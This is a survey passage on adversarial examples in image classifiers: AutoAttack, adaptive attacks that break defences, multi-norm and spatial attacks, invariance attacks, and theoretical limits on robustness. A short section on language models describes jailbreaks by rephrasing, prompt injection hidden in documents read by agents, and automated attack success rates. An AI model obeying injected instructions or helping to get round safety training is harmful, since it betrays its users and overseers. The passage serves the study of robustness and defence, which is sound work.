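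Two of the results reported for the ensemble looked odd to Tramèr and colleagues. At a budget of 0.02, the ensemble did better than a leading adversarially trained network, which was unlikely for a defence not trained on attacked images. PGD was also less effective from a random start than from the original image. Both results probably arose because the attacks used only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. Ten such steps can move a pixel value from its original level to either limit of the budget, but a value that starts halfway to one limit cannot reach the other.

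Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%. With 50 steps it fell to 20%, with 250 steps to 10%, and with three repetitions to 7%. Tramèr and colleagues then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and moves along the class boundary towards the original. This reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating the attack a few times reduced it to 0%. The original tests had included several attacks, but three of them were minor variants of PGD and shared its weakness.

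### AutoAttack

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy had worked on all 13 defences. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, pursued a more modest goal, a minimum test that anyone could run without tuning. AutoAttack consists of four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if it survives them all:

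1. APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget. At set points it halves them if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and resumes from the best image so far.
2. APGD-DLR does the same with a different loss and targets nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error, again for nine target classes.
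4. Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

The new loss in the second attack, the difference of logits ratio, solves the problem of extreme scores. In its basic form it is

$$\text{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

where z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 8 and 5, the loss is −2/5 = −0.4. Multiplying every score by 100 changes neither the prediction nor this loss. It does, however, raise the correct class's probability from 0.88 to a value that a computer rounds to 1, so cross-entropy no longer has a usable gradient. On one network by Pang and colleagues, APGD-CE left 89.5% accuracy and APGD-DLR left 0.0%.

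Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for perturbations of up to 8/255 or 0.031. Two of the less familiar entries date from 2019. Mustafa and colleagues trained networks to keep the classes apart in their hidden layers, and Zhang and Wang generated their training attacks without using labels.

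| Defence | Reported robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, robust self-training | 62.5% | 59.5% |
| Uesato and colleagues, unlabelled images | 56.3% | 56.0% |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, pre-training | 57.4% | 54.9% |
| Rice and colleagues, PGD with early stopping | 58.0% | 53.4% |
| TRADES | 56.4% | 53.1% |
| Qin and colleagues, LLR | 52.8% | 52.8% |
| Mądry and colleagues, PGD training | 47.0% | 44.0% |
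| Wong and colleagues, one step | 46.1% | 43.2% |
| Shafahi and colleagues, free training | 46.2% | 41.5% |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, CURE | 41.4% | 38.5% |
| Zhang and Wang | 60.6% | 36.6% |
| Xiao and colleagues, k-winners | 52.4% | 18.5% |
| Mustafa and colleagues | 32.3% | 0.3% |

The first ten defences lost less than five points each. Those of Qin and colleagues and Uesato and colleagues lost almost nothing because both teams had already targeted every wrong class in their own tests. Early stopping still matched TRADES under the stronger test. Zhang and Wang's network had appeared to beat Mądry and colleagues' by more than 13 points, but in fact trailed it by seven.

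RobustBench based a public ranking on this test. Croce and colleagues generally admit only models that have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input and run no optimisation loop on the input. These conditions exclude the main sources of the three kinds of masking that Athalye and colleagues described. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the ranking also lists each model's lowest accuracy under any known attack, so a successful adaptive attack can correct an AutoAttack score.

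### Where AutoAttack falls short

AutoAttack is still the standard tool in 2026, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) confirms, but it can make a defence look much stronger than it is. A k-winners network kept 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while a similar one kept 0.16% under the adaptive attack of Tramèr and colleagues. Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, cites a later attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. This later attack handles networks in which one part of the attack's loss has a much larger gradient than the other, which pulls the search in a poor direction.

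Defences that purify images with a diffusion model have been particularly hard to test, because they combine random choices with a long chain of computations. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues found in 2025 that earlier tests had computed the gradients incorrectly and used too few random draws. With both errors fixed, the apparent robustness collapsed, even when the defence took a majority vote. The certificates from randomized smoothing are not affected, because they rely on a proof rather than on attacks having failed.

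Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, criticise AutoAttack for testing a single budget and not indicating how close it came to the worst case. They ran a large pool of attacks on 30 models, found the smallest harmful change for each image, and used these to plot robust accuracy at every budget. An attack scores 100% if it matches this curve. On 13 models held out for testing, AutoAttack scored between 98.3% and 99.7% in ℓ∞, but as low as 93.7% in ℓ2. A selection of attacks from the pool scored at least 99.1% in ℓ∞ and 98.4% in ℓ2. The comparison favours that selection because the same pool defines the curve. The curve also leaves out any change that every attack missed. Even so, the small gap in ℓ∞ suggests that AutoAttack's usual scores are reasonably accurate for ordinary adversarially trained models.

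The choice of budget affected the rankings more. In ℓ2, changing it moved 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models by at least five places. Some movement is inevitable because the ranking at a budget of zero depends only on clean accuracy. In ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues saw only one pair of models swap places at a budget above the usual one.

Language models may eventually take over designing adaptive attacks, a task that Tramèr and colleagues thought could not be automated. In a 2025 benchmark that Talluri describes, the best agent broke 75% of defences written as simplified exercises but only 13% of those in researchers' original code. A stronger model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the defences in original code. AI systems have become much better at programming and security research since then, so these figures probably understate what they can do now.

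### Searching for failures in trained agents

The 2019 DeepMind programme that Kohli and colleagues described also tested reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from rewards through trial and error. The tester looks for situations where the agent fails, which random testing can easily miss.

DeepMind researchers tested agents that drove a simulated car or controlled a simulated humanoid body. Failures of the finished agents were too rare to learn from, so the researchers used records of earlier versions, which had failed more often during training. They trained a network on these records to predict which starting conditions were dangerous, then tested the finished agent mainly on those. They weighted the results to correct for this selection, which gave an unbiased estimate of the overall failure rate. The method found failures orders of magnitude faster than random testing.

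Another DeepMind team searched for mazes in which navigation agents failed. The team repeatedly changed the layout and kept the versions on which an agent did worst. Agents whose average performance matched people's still failed to reach the goal in some surprisingly simple mazes. Agents with quite different network designs also failed in many of these mazes.

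## Attacks other than small pixel changes

Robust accuracy, even when carefully measured, applies only to the changes that the test allowed. For most of the defences described so far, the test allowed only changes within one budget under one norm, but an attacker may choose a different kind of change.

### Resisting several norms at once

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on ℓ∞ attacks, which could change each value in an image by at most 0.03. The network kept 50.7% accuracy under such attacks but only 16.0% under ℓ1 attacks, whose absolute changes could add up to at most 12. An ℓ1 attack can use the whole 12 to turn four pixels from black to white, and the network had never trained on a change larger than 0.03 to any value. An ℓ∞ attack can make a larger total change, about 92, by changing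 all 3,072 values by 0.03.

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) traced the failure on MNIST to thresholds that ℓ∞ training produced. These thresholds, which Mądry and colleagues had also seen, set faint pixels to zero. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 cannot raise a black pixel above the threshold, but an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can raise a few pixels well above it. The gradient is zero below the threshold, so gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks mostly fail, while gradient-free attacks succeed.

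Tramèr and Boneh also proved that robustness to one norm can rule out robustness to another. In an artificial task from Tsipras and colleagues, each input has one strong feature, which usually equals the label (+1 or −1), and many weak features, whose means are η or −η. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η can reverse the weak features but not the strong one, so a classifier that averages the weak features fails. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature, so a classifier that uses it fails, but the same budget spread over 10,000 weak features moves each by only 0.0002.

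No combination of features resists both attacks. After an ℓ∞ attack, a positive input has a strong feature that is usually +1 and weak features with means of −η. After an ℓ1 attack, a negative input has the same distribution, because the attacker has flipped its strong feature and left the weak ones alone. Any answer the classifier gives is wrong for one of the two, so its average error over the two attacks is at least one-half, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

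Results on this task may not hold for photographs, so Tramèr and Boneh measured the conflict on CIFAR-10. They attacked each training image in several ways and trained either on the most harmful result ("max") or on all of them ("avg"). Networks trained for a single attack kept 71.0% accuracy against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255 and 66.2% against ℓ1 changes of up to about 7.8. If the two goals did not conflict, one network could keep 66.2% against an attacker who picks the more harmful of the two attacks for each image. Max training kept 61.1% and avg training 59.4%. On MNIST, with attacks in three norms, accuracy was only about 50%, partly because the networks again learned thresholds and masked their gradients.

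Max training runs a separate attack for each norm and compares only the final results. Maini and colleagues improved the attack with multi steepest descent, which compares the norms at every step. Each time, it computes one gradient, takes a trial step for each norm, projects each result back into that norm's budget and continues from the one with the highest loss. The CIFAR-10 results below are for a ResNet-18, and the last column counts an image only if the model classified it correctly under every attack.

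| Training attack | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞, 0.03 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| ℓ1 only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Max | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Avg | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

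Multi steepest descent was 2.7 points less robust to ℓ∞ attacks than ℓ∞ training, but it resisted ℓ2 attacks better than ℓ2 training did, so training against several norms does not always reduce robustness to each one. The 7.9% for ℓ1 training is another case of masking, since the network resisted the gradient attack used in its training but not gradient-free attacks. On MNIST, multi steepest descent reached 58.4% accuracy against all three norms, compared with 42.1% for max training. It was also easier to tune. About 40% of the settings tried gave more than 50% accuracy, while a tenth of those tried for max training gave more than 40% accuracy.

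### Rotations and shifts

A slightly rotated photograph looks the same to a person but differs from the original at almost every pixel, so it falls outside any small norm bound. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's width and height. The worst combination of rotation and shift for each image reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 network trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks did little better, at 6%.

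This attack has only three adjustable numbers, an angle and two distances, so the researchers could try 775 combinations per image. Gradient steps worked badly, leaving the ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 63% accuracy, while picking the worst of ten random combinations left it with 20%. The loss has many low peaks across angles and positions, and gradient steps stop at one of them. Mądry and colleagues had not seen this problem with ℓ∞ attacks, where different runs ended at similar losses.

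Training on randomly rotated and shifted images raised worst-case accuracy to 59% on CIFAR-10 but barely helped on ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues therefore trained on the worst of ten random versions of each image, and at test time took a majority vote of the model's predictions on several random versions of the input. Together, these two changes raised worst-case accuracy to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

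An attacker can also combine different kinds of change. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network against two attacks, an ℓ∞ change and a rotation with a shift, using whichever was worse. The network was 65.7% accurate when the attacker had to choose one attack, and 56.0% accurate when the attacker could combine them, using part of the budget for each. Combining ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes in the same way lowered a similar network's accuracy by only three points.

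### Moving brightness between pixels

The Wasserstein distance treats an image's brightness as material that someone has to carry from pixel to pixel. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, proposed it as a budget. Scale two images x and y so that each one's brightness adds up to 1. Let Πᵢⱼ be the amount carried from pixel i to pixel j, and Cᵢⱼ the cost of carrying one unit that far. The distance is the cost of the cheapest plan that turns x into y:

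$$d_W(x,y)=\min_{\Pi\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_j\Pi_{ij}=x_i,\;\; \sum_i\Pi_{ij}=y_j$$

This measure depends on how much brightness has to move between pixels, and how far. Shifting a black-and-white pattern by one pixel is therefore a small change, although some pixel values change completely. Turning the whole image slightly greyer is a small ℓ∞ change, but it can be a large one by this measure because brightness may have to move a long way.

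With a budget of 0.1, enough to move a tenth of the image's brightness by one pixel, the attack lowered an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. Adversarial training with the same attack raised accuracy under attack to 76%, with 80.7% accuracy on unmodified images. The 76% probably overestimates the network's robustness. According to *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020), the 2019 attack was substantially weakened by its approximate projection, which produced changes much smaller than the budget allowed.

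### Stickers and other physical patches

A patch attack changes a limited area of the scene as much as the attacker likes, and the patch has to keep working as the camera moves. Eykholt and colleagues' stop-sign stickers are one example, and other researchers have fooled face recognition with custom glasses frames. Norms describe such attacks poorly. A black sticker on white lettering changes some pixel values by almost 1, and an ℓ∞ budget that large would rule out almost nothing. Wong and colleagues noted that some work on physical attacks had still used ordinary norms with larger budgets, when a different threat model might have been more natural.

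### Attacks that the defender did not foresee

Each of these defences trains on the attack it will later face, but a real attacker may use a new one. For example, advertisers may alter their images to get past an ad blocker trained only on earlier ones. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) measured how well robustness to one attack carries over to others. They trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, then scored them on six kinds of attack: ℓ1 changes, elastic warping, changes to the compressed JPEG data, and fog, snow and striped noise in patterns chosen to cause errors. A score of 100 means that a network does as well against an attack as networks trained for it.

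The average score was 14.0 after ordinary training and 50.7 after the best ℓ2 training. Training on one norm therefore gives some protection against very different changes, though not against fog. Training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks together took twice the computation and raised the average to only 50.9.

Training with larger ℓ∞ budgets eventually made networks less resistant to other kinds of attack. As the training budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255, the score against ℓ∞ attacks improved from 72.1 to 89.1, but the score on the six unseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 37.5, and it was 31.8 at 32/255. Someone who tested only against ℓ∞ attacks would have chosen the 16/255 network over the 4/255 one, despite its lower score on unseen attacks. AugMix, which mixes randomly altered copies of each training image and uses no attacks, raised a standard network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 without lowering its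 clean accuracy.

### When the true class changes

A model can also be too robust. In an invariance attack, the attacker changes what the image shows without changing the model's prediction. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an MNIST classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, with a threshold of 0.5. This classifier is robust to almost any ℓ∞ change smaller than 0.5. But if an attacker turns a 1 into a 4 by adding grey strokes of brightness 0.45, the threshold removes the strokes and the classifier still labels the image "1".

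To make such images automatically, the researchers took a test digit, looked for a similar training image of a different digit, and moved the first towards the second within the budget. Forty people then labelled the results. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the attack changed the digit that people saw in 21% of cases. A version that altered about 25 of the 784 pixels succeeded in 55% of cases. On the successful images from this version, an ordinary network agreed with people 54% of the time, while a network designed to resist changes to a few pixels agreed only 38% of the time. The ℓ∞ images showed no such difference, because the ordinary network misclassified all of them too.

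A larger budget makes the problem worse. Robustness is harmless as long as the budget is smaller than the smallest change that alters an image's true class. Beyond that point, a model that never changes its answer within the budget must be wrong about some of the altered images. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, using a network with 87% certified accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.4. On images that the researchers altered by hand within that budget, the network agreed with people only 12% of the time, about as often as chance. Its certificates correctly guaranteed that its answer would not change, but that answer was usually wrong for the altered images. The hand-made changes altered the digit that people saw in 88% of cases at 0.4, compared with 26% at the usual budget of 0.3.

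A better distance is hard to construct. If a distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, anyone could classify a new image perfectly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. Constructing such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the original task.

This problem was hard to see in photographs in 2019 because the usual budgets are so small. Jacobsen and colleagues needed an ℓ2 change of 23.2 to remove a tennis ball from an ImageNet picture. Invariance became noticeable on CIFAR-10 once networks were much more robust, when Bartoldson and colleagues found that some images attacked at 8/255 no longer clearly showed their original class.

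### The case against small norms, and for them

Gilmer and Hendrycks, who called this kind of robustness too narrow in the Distill exchange, had two objections to the focus on small norms, one of which concerns security. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), by Gilmer and colleagues, argues that researchers who study a threat model for security reasons should describe at least one realistic situation in which it applies. An attacker who can use a sticker or a different photograph has little reason to keep every pixel within 8/255.

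The other is their point that small changes are a symptom of a wider weakness. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, supported this with measurements. For a linear classifier, the error rate μ under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ determines the ℓ2 distance from the clean image to the nearest error:

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

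This expression gives the certified radius in randomized smoothing. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 5.5, more than 20 times that distance, yet it causes errors only 1% of the time because random noise mostly cancels out in a linear model.

Deep networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues tested the linear prediction by finding the noise level at which each test image had a 1% error rate and using PGD to look for the nearest error. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, most images lay close to the prediction, so adversarial examples were about as close as the errors in noise would suggest. Training on noisy images increased the distance to the nearest error, and adversarial training reduced errors in noise. A related theorem shows that, for any classifier, if 1% of the noisy copies of an image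 are misclassified at σ = 0.1, at least half of the copies lie within 0.23 of an error.

Progress against Gaussian noise does not necessarily help with other kinds of corruption. In the fog test that Hendrycks and Gilmer cited, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%. They called for harder and more varied test sets.

The case for small norms starts from Goodfellow's point that a small change leaves an image's original label correct. If an adversarial example were any input on which an attacker makes the model disagree with a person, people would have to label every altered image. A norm also lets researchers compare results, or even prove them. Jacobsen and colleagues call norm robustness a useful benchmark task, although their own attacks exploit its flaws. Even MNIST networks did badly against three norms at once, so the benchmark was far from solved. The results of Kang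 and colleagues support both sides. Training on a norm also improved robustness to unseen attacks, but a model's score in that norm poorly predicted the size of the improvement.

### Tests with many attacks in 2025 and 2026

Later work has extended tests to more kinds of attack faster than it has improved the defences. Talluri describes MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark that ran nine attacks at 20 strengths each on 16 models. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack, accuracy was below random guessing, even for models whose average accuracy had improved. In his own 2026 tests of leading CIFAR-10 models, worst-case robustness was 23.5 points below the average across several kinds of attack. A 2025 method by Dai and colleagues retrains a model as new attacks appear and is meant to preserve its resistance to the old ones. It worked against more than 100 combinations of attacks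 but offers no guarantee against kinds of attack that were not used in training.

An attack's ℓ1 budget limits the total change to an image but not how that change is spread across pixels. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the ℓ1 budget fixed but also limited the change to each pixel value. In all 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinary model they tested, some limit of 32/255 or less preserved at least 95% of the attack's success. The largest change to any value typically fell by 80%. ℓ1 attacks on ordinary models therefore do not depend on a few heavily changed pixels, and a defence that only removed such pixels would not stop them. Results for adversarially trained models varied more.

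### Language models

Text has no equivalent of the limit on pixel changes, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while rewording the whole sentence can leave it unchanged. Attackers who want a chatbot to give a harmful answer may rephrase the request, add text to it or spread it over several messages. They can also hide instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent will read, an attack called prompt injection.

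The basic method of adversarial training also applies to language models. Developers look for prompts that draw harmful answers from the current model, then train it to refuse them while still answering ordinary requests. Finding these prompts is harder than finding adversarial images because words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by small amounts. Some methods instead alter the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. A norm can limit the size of those changes, but nobody can translate that limit into a set of sentences that the model will handle safely.

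Defences for language models have also looked stronger than they were. Talluri reports that Geisler and colleagues raised the success rate against a defended model from 2% to 50% by changing the objective their attack optimised, much as a change of loss had exposed weak image defences. Talluri also describes work in which a second language model rewrote failed prompts and succeeded 60% to 80% of the time within about 20 attempts. Agents are vulnerable too. GPT-4o completed 69% of a set of tasks normally but 45% under prompt injection. GPT-4o is now far behind the best models, and none of these figures isolates the effect of adversarial training. But they do show that a low success rate for known attacks is weak evidence of safety when the attacker can write anything.

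## Whether adversarial examples can be eliminated in principle

After many defences failed, researchers asked whether a robust image classifier could exist at all. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) listed four possible reasons why every known classifier was vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, learning one takes too much data, learning one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

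### Why most points on a sphere lie near a boundary

The best-known argument that no robust classifier exists is in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018; published at ICLR 2019). The argument relies on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, nearly all of the space lies close to any set that fills a reasonable share of it.

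A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. On a sphere of radius 1 in that many dimensions, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√3,072, or 0.018. Nearly every point therefore lies within 0.05 of the equator, whichever direction is north, while two random points are about 1.4 apart. If a classifier splits the sphere at the equator, an attacker can push almost any point across with a change of 0.05.

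A boundary of another shape would not help. Among all sets that cover half the sphere, a hemisphere gains the least area when it expands by a distance ε in every direction. Shafahi and colleagues applied this fact to all the points that a classifier does not assign to class c. If they cover at least half the sphere, expanding that region by ε covers nearly everything. Only the points left over are safe members of class c. For a random point of class c, the probability that the classifier gets it wrong, or that a change of at most ε moves it out of the class, is at least

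$$1 - V_c\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}}\; e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$$

Here n is the number of dimensions, and V_c is the highest density of class c relative to an even spread over the sphere. The formula includes V_c because a class could be concentrated in the few regions that are safe from adversarial changes. If two classes are each spread evenly over a hemisphere, V_c = 2, and the formula gives a probability of at least 97% for n = 3,072 and ε = 0.05.

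The theorem covers even a perfect classifier, because it counts every change that moves a point out of its class's region. In the hemisphere example, the moved point belongs to the other class, so the classifier has made no mistake. The theorem therefore matters for security only if the change leaves the true class the same, as people usually assume for small changes to photographs.

### The bound for images depends on the norm

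Images with values between 0 and 1 lie in a cube, not on a sphere. For an ℓ2 budget of ε, and a class to which the classifier assigns at most half the cube, the corresponding probability is at least

$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

where U_c is the highest density of class c, and a value of 1 means that its images fill the cube evenly. (The paper's final formula has 2π in the exponent, but the lemma behind it gives π.) If U_c were 1, at least 85% of images would be vulnerable or misclassified at the customary CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, and 99% at a budget of 1. The number of pixels does not appear in the formula, but the cube's diagonal is √n, so a change of fixed length becomes relatively smaller as images grow.

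The same formula holds for ℓ∞, but it is nearly useless there. At 8/255 it gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. A tighter version guarantees that 13% of images are vulnerable if images are spread evenly over the cube and each of ten classes fills a tenth of it. A classifier that checks only whether the first pixel value is above ½ shows why the norm matters. Changing that value by 0.5 is always enough to reach the boundary, but changing it by 8/255 is enough for only about 6% of evenly spread images. Shafahi and colleagues pointed out that some sets expand almost as slowly as their ℓ∞ bound allows, so a better proof could not strengthen the bound much.

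### How spread out real images are

Photographs occupy only a tiny part of the cube, where a random point looks like television static. Nobody can measure U_c, the peak density of a class, directly, but certificates put a lower limit on it. Salman and colleagues certified 20% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 3. If the images filled the cube evenly, no more than about 3 in 100 trillion could be safe at that radius. At least one class must therefore be about seven trillion times denser in places than an even spread. For a class that dense, the formula does not guarantee that adversarial examples exist at a budget of 0.5.

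Shafahi and colleagues also tested whether more pixels make robustness harder to achieve. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of copies, and proved that the ℓ2 change needed to fool every classifier grows by a factor of b. The image's ℓ2 norm grows by the same factor, so resolution alone does not change how robust a classifier can be relative to the size of the image. Ordinary networks did become easier to fool on the larger digits, which the researchers attributed to training. CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool than networks for digits of nearly the same size, with or without adversarial training. The researchers suggested that more varied images have a lower limit on robustness, but imperfect training could also explain the difference.

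Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that robustness requires crowded data. They scaled inputs to lie in a ball of radius 1. If a classifier's error under ℓ2 attacks of size ε is at most δ, then at least one class has a share of at least 1 − δ of its images in a set of volume

$$\text{at most } C\,e^{-n\varepsilon}$$

where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.01, the set fills less than a ten-trillionth of the region. Crowding is not sufficient, because two classes could crowd into the same place. But if each class has its own small set, and few of its images lie within 2ε of another class's set, a robust classifier exists.

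In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank the same photographs to a range of sizes. As resolution increased, the share of the space that each class occupied fell exponentially, contrary to the assumption behind the impossibility theorems. Yet attacks needed a smaller mean squared change per pixel to fool the networks, even those with added protection. High dimension thus matters in practice, but apparently not for the reason given in the theorems. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues left open whether the cause is the data or the design of the networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) supports a role for the network, because it applies concentration arguments to networks with random weights.

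### What human vision shows

The theorems apply to any rule that assigns labels to images, including a person's judgement. Bubeck and colleagues, and Pal and colleagues, therefore treat people's resistance to small changes as evidence that robust classifiers exist. The argument is strong for changes too faint to see, because a person cannot react to them.

Human vision is weaker evidence that adversarial examples can be eliminated at the perturbation sizes researchers usually test. Nobody can compute the gradients of a person's visual system, so nobody has run a white-box attack on one. The people in the 2024 scaling study saw images designed to fool a network rather than a person, and their estimated accuracy was still only about 90%. Human vision also does not show that a computer can learn the same robustness from labelled photographs.

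### Rare errors close to every point

Other versions of the concentration argument count only real errors. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, introduces a task whose true classes are always known. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which sphere the point is on.

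In "Adversarial Spheres", a network trained on 50 million random points to tell two concentric spheres apart made no errors on 20 million new ones. A PGD attack that kept each point on its own sphere, so that its class could not change, still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

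If a classifier is right on a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance to its nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt n}$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal distribution function from randomized smoothing. An error rate of 1% allows an average distance of 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million allows 0.23. Doubling that last distance would require an error rate of about 10⁻²⁵. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) cites a similar result for strings of n bits, in which an attacker who can change a multiple of √n bits raises the error rate from 1% to 50%.

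These limits disappear if the classifier makes no errors. That is easy on the spheres because, as Bubeck and colleagues pointed out, a classifier can measure the length of the input. Gilmer and colleagues found that a simpler network, which adds up weighted squares of the coordinates, learned a perfect rule from unlimited data. When they limited it to a million examples, most of its 500 weights were outside the range needed for perfect accuracy, yet it made no errors on 20 million random points. The effects of the faulty weights averaged out on a typical input, but an attacker could choose a point where they did not.

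On MNIST, the data do not impose the same limit. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of images but lies at an average distance of 6.59. The errors of a trained network with a 0.7% error rate were at an average distance of only 1.3. Digits vary far more in some directions than in others, so errors could in principle lie far out in a direction of high variation. Robustness can therefore improve without a lower error rate, as it does in adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

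### A robust classifier that is infeasible to find

Bubeck and colleagues argued that data is probably not the main obstacle to robustness. If a robust classifier exists among N candidates, the number of examples needed to find it grows only with the logarithm of N. But checking every candidate could take exponential time, and they constructed a task that no algorithm in a broad family can solve efficiently.

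Statistical query algorithms use averages over the data, known only to within a small error, rather than individual examples. Gradient descent fits this description because the gradient of the training loss is an average over examples. In a task constructed to be hard for such algorithms, both classes look like the same Gaussian cloud in most directions. The classes are well separated in a few hidden directions, but their averages, variances and many higher moments there match those of a Gaussian, so the queries reveal almost nothing about where those directions are. A classifier that relied on the hidden directions would withstand large changes to its inputs. However, finding a classifier that withstands even small changes takes exponentially many queries, while an ordinary linear classifier that works on clean inputs is easy to learn.

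The theorem proves that computation can be the obstacle to robustness, but not that it is for photographs, because nobody has shown that their classes are hidden in this way. The theorem also doesn't cover algorithms that use individual examples, such as nearest-neighbour search, although Bubeck and colleagues expected those to fail too.

Recent work shows how much robustness depends on assumptions about the data. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) describes a method that takes a classifier and returns a similar one with fewer inputs near its boundary, for any data distribution. The guaranteed radius is smaller than the assumed radius by a factor of √d, where d is the number of input values, and in general no method can do much better. For CIFAR-10, that would reduce an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 to 0.009. Learning a robust classifier from scratch, with no assumptions about the data, can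 take exponentially many examples.

### Lower bounds from pairs of images

In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) avoided assumptions about density by working with actual images. If an attacker can turn an image of a cat and an image of a horse into the same image, any classifier must get at least one of them wrong under attack. The attacker can do this when the two originals are no more than 2ε apart, by moving both to the midpoint.

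To turn this into a bound, they took k images from each of two classes and matched as many pairs as possible across the classes, using each image only once and pairing two images only if the attacker could make them identical. With M pairs, the error under attack is at least M/(2k), so 400 pairs among 2,000 images per class mean an error of at least 10%. The bound is exact for the chosen images, because some classifier achieves it. The calculation is a case of optimal transport, the problem of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. Here, moving an image onto one of the other class costs 0 if the attacker can make the two identical, and 1 otherwise.

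Bhagoji and colleagues computed a lower bound on error using 2,000 training images from each of two CIFAR-10 classes. In ℓ∞, the bound was zero up to a budget of about 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' measurements for all ten classes, which imply that no two training images from different classes can be perturbed into the same image until the budget reaches 0.106. Under ℓ2 attacks, PGD-trained networks had higher error than the lower bound, and the gap was widest on CIFAR-10. Training on CIFAR-10 failed completely beyond an ℓ2 budget of 1.5.

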